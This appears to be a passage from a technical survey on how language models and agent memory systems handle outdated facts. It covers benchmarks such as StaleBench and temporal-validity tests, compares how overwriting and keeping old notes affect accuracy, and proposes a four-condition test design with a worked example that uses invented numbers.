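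Models still relied heavily on surface information such as dates and web addresses. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points when the researchers swapped the dates of the correct and outdated pages without changing the text, and by 23.6 points when they swapped the web addresses of the correct pages with those of pages containing false claims. A site that republishes old news under a new date could therefore bring back outdated answers, even in a system that handles accurately dated pages well.

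### Old facts in an agent's memory

An AI agent that works with someone for months usually stores what it learns as short notes and searches them later. After a while it has several versions of the same fact. Suppose it recorded that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and later recorded that he rides for TotalEnergies. The question "Which team does Sagan ride for now?" matches both notes.

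*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how often the old note is found first. It uses 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, taken from TempLAMA, the dated Wikidata statements described earlier. It writes each version of a fact into the memory in order, then asks for the current one. Much as in EvolvingQA, the first note found is scored as current, stale (the right subject with an old value) or a miss (the wrong fact).

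On the 468 facts kept for testing, a memory that stores everything and searches by similarity returned the stale note first for 53.0% of the questions, the current note for 46.4%, and the wrong fact for the rest. This is close to choosing between the two versions at random. Putting the more recent of the two best matches first raised the current note's share to 92.5%.

But the answers did not improve to match. Murshed gave two language models the top five notes, without dates, and asked the same questions. With the reordered notes, GLM-4.6 rose only from 61.1% to 67.7% correct, and Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 55.8% to 32.9%. The old note was still among the five, below the new one. Reordering did help Qwen when Murshed reversed the list, which put the new note after the old one. In HoH, the smaller Qwen 2.5 model also did better when the newest text came last.

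To isolate the effect of the old notes, Murshed compared two memories that returned the same first note for all 468 questions. The first memory kept every version, so some of the other four notes it returned were old. The second overwrote the old note whenever a new version arrived.

| Memory | Dates shown? | Qwen 2.5 14B correct | GLM-4.6 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps old versions | No | 32.7% | 68.4% |
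| Overwrites old versions | No | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| Keeps old versions | Yes | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Overwrites old versions | Yes | 98.3% | 97.2% |

The two memories would score the same if judged only on the first search result, although Qwen's accuracy differs by 65.6 points between them. Murshed therefore also reports contamination, the share of questions for which the top five notes include both a current and a stale version. Contamination was 99.8% for the memory that keeps everything and 0% for the one that overwrites.

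Showing the year with each note removed almost the whole difference, although dates alone did little in the poisoning experiment. The model had only one old document in that experiment, but here it could compare both versions, and the later year was always right. The notes were also single sentences written from templates, and much of HoH's difficulty may come from longer passages in which the date is one detail among many.

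Overwriting has drawbacks too. An agent that has deleted the Bora-Hansgrohe note can't say which team Sagan used to ride for. Overwriting also requires the agent to recognise that two notes are about the same fact. A program that searched for the full name found the current note first for 97.2% of questions, but for only 16.9% when later notes used short forms such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard.

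Murshed also tested memory systems that developers already use, on 150 facts. Graphiti marks an old fact as no longer valid but keeps it, which in principle preserves the history. But its default search ignored those marks and returned the current fact first only 34.7% of the time. When Murshed ranked valid facts first, this rose to 83.3%, and the share of correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%. Murshed also rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a language model edits or deletes old notes when a new one arrives. With GLM-4.6 as the editor, 98.0% of the answers were correct. With the smaller Qwen model, the notes returned for 13.3% of the facts contained no version of the fact, because the model had also deleted notes about other people.

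### When a label gives the old version away

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) proposes that the old and new versions in such tests be identical except for the changed value, and that neither contain words such as "old", "current" or "deprecated". One pair consists of "The SESSION_TIMEOUT setting is 1800 seconds in config.py" and the same sentence with 3600 in place of 1800. Only the order in which the memory received them shows which is newer.

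An earlier version of the test marked old facts with the word "OUTDATED". When Yadav removed the marker, accuracy fell by 14 points for a system that retrieves notes and has a language model rank them, and by 18 points for a memory system that uses similarity and a language model to detect changes. It fell by only 4 points for Yadav's proposed method, which replaces a fact whenever a new value arrives for the same subject and relation. The marker had therefore made the simpler systems look better than they were. If the earlier test was as small as the current ones, with 20 to 30 cases each, a 14-point drop is three or four questions.

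The rule doesn't always hide which value is newer. With no marker, a standard retrieval system that had to answer gave the old value in 35% to 40% of cases on three of the tests, but in only 15% on the fourth, which covered software versions. A model can guess that version 5.0.2 came after 4.1.7. A careful tester would therefore include some cases where the newer value is lower than the old one.

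A test can also be impossible for some systems. If the model sees two undated sentences that differ only in a number, even a perfect reader can only guess which number is current. Yadav's method scored 95% to 100% on the four tests, while standard retrieval scored 20% to 47% when it could decline to answer. But Yadav's method used the order of arrival, which the standard system discarded. Murshed's results suggest that showing the dates to the model would have closed much of that gap.

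Yadav also develops MemStrata, the system that performed best. All the tests used one 7-billion-parameter model to answer. The step that extracts the subject and relation worked only about 44% of the time on less tidy sentences, compared with about 97% on the templates.

### Four conditions to separate the causes

Most of these experiments change several things at once. A tester can separate the causes by asking the same question four times, with different text in the prompt:

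| Text in the prompt | What an outdated answer means |
|---|---|
| None | The old fact comes from the weights. |
| New text only | The model kept its old answer despite the text, or misread the text. |
| Old text only | The model followed the old text or already held the same old answer. |
| Old and new text | The model failed to choose the current version. |

The result in the "old text only" row has two possible causes, which we can distinguish by checking the model's answer without text. If a model answers "Lagarde" with no text and "Draghi" after reading an article from 2018, the article changed its answer. If it answers "Draghi" both times, the article may have had no effect. The poisoning experiment therefore counts only questions that the model first answered correctly.

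The old and new passages should follow Yadav's rule, and the tester can add unrelated passages to keep the total the same in each condition. The tester should run the test with the old passage first and again with the new passage first, since Llama and Qwen reacted to order in opposite ways. The tester should also show the dates in one run and hide them in another. Facts that never changed should go through the same steps, to measure how often added text makes an answer wrong for reasons other than a change in the fact.

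To predict what users will see, the tester also needs to know how often the real search returns each combination. If $p_c$ is the share of questions with combination $c$, and $O_c$ is the rate of outdated answers on those questions, then

$$\text{outdated accuracy} = \sum_c p_c\,O_c.$$

With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Text found | Share of questions | Outdated answers | Contribution |
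|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 10% | 60% | 6.0 points |
| New only | 35% | 3% | 1.1 points |
| Old only | 10% | 80% | 8.0 points |
| Both | 45% | 15% | 6.8 points |

Overall, 21.8% of the answers are outdated. Deleting every old document would move questions from "both" to "new only" and from "old only" to "neither", which would lower the total to 14.4%. Of those 14.4 points, 12 come from questions where the search finds nothing and the model answers from its weights. Better search or newer training would help with those questions, but further cleaning of the collection wouldn't.

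The estimate assumes that questions behave the same way when they move from one group to another. That may be wrong, because a fact whose only document is old is probably obscure, and the model may have no memory of it. If the tester runs all four conditions on every question, they can measure the rates for each group separately and don't need this assumption.
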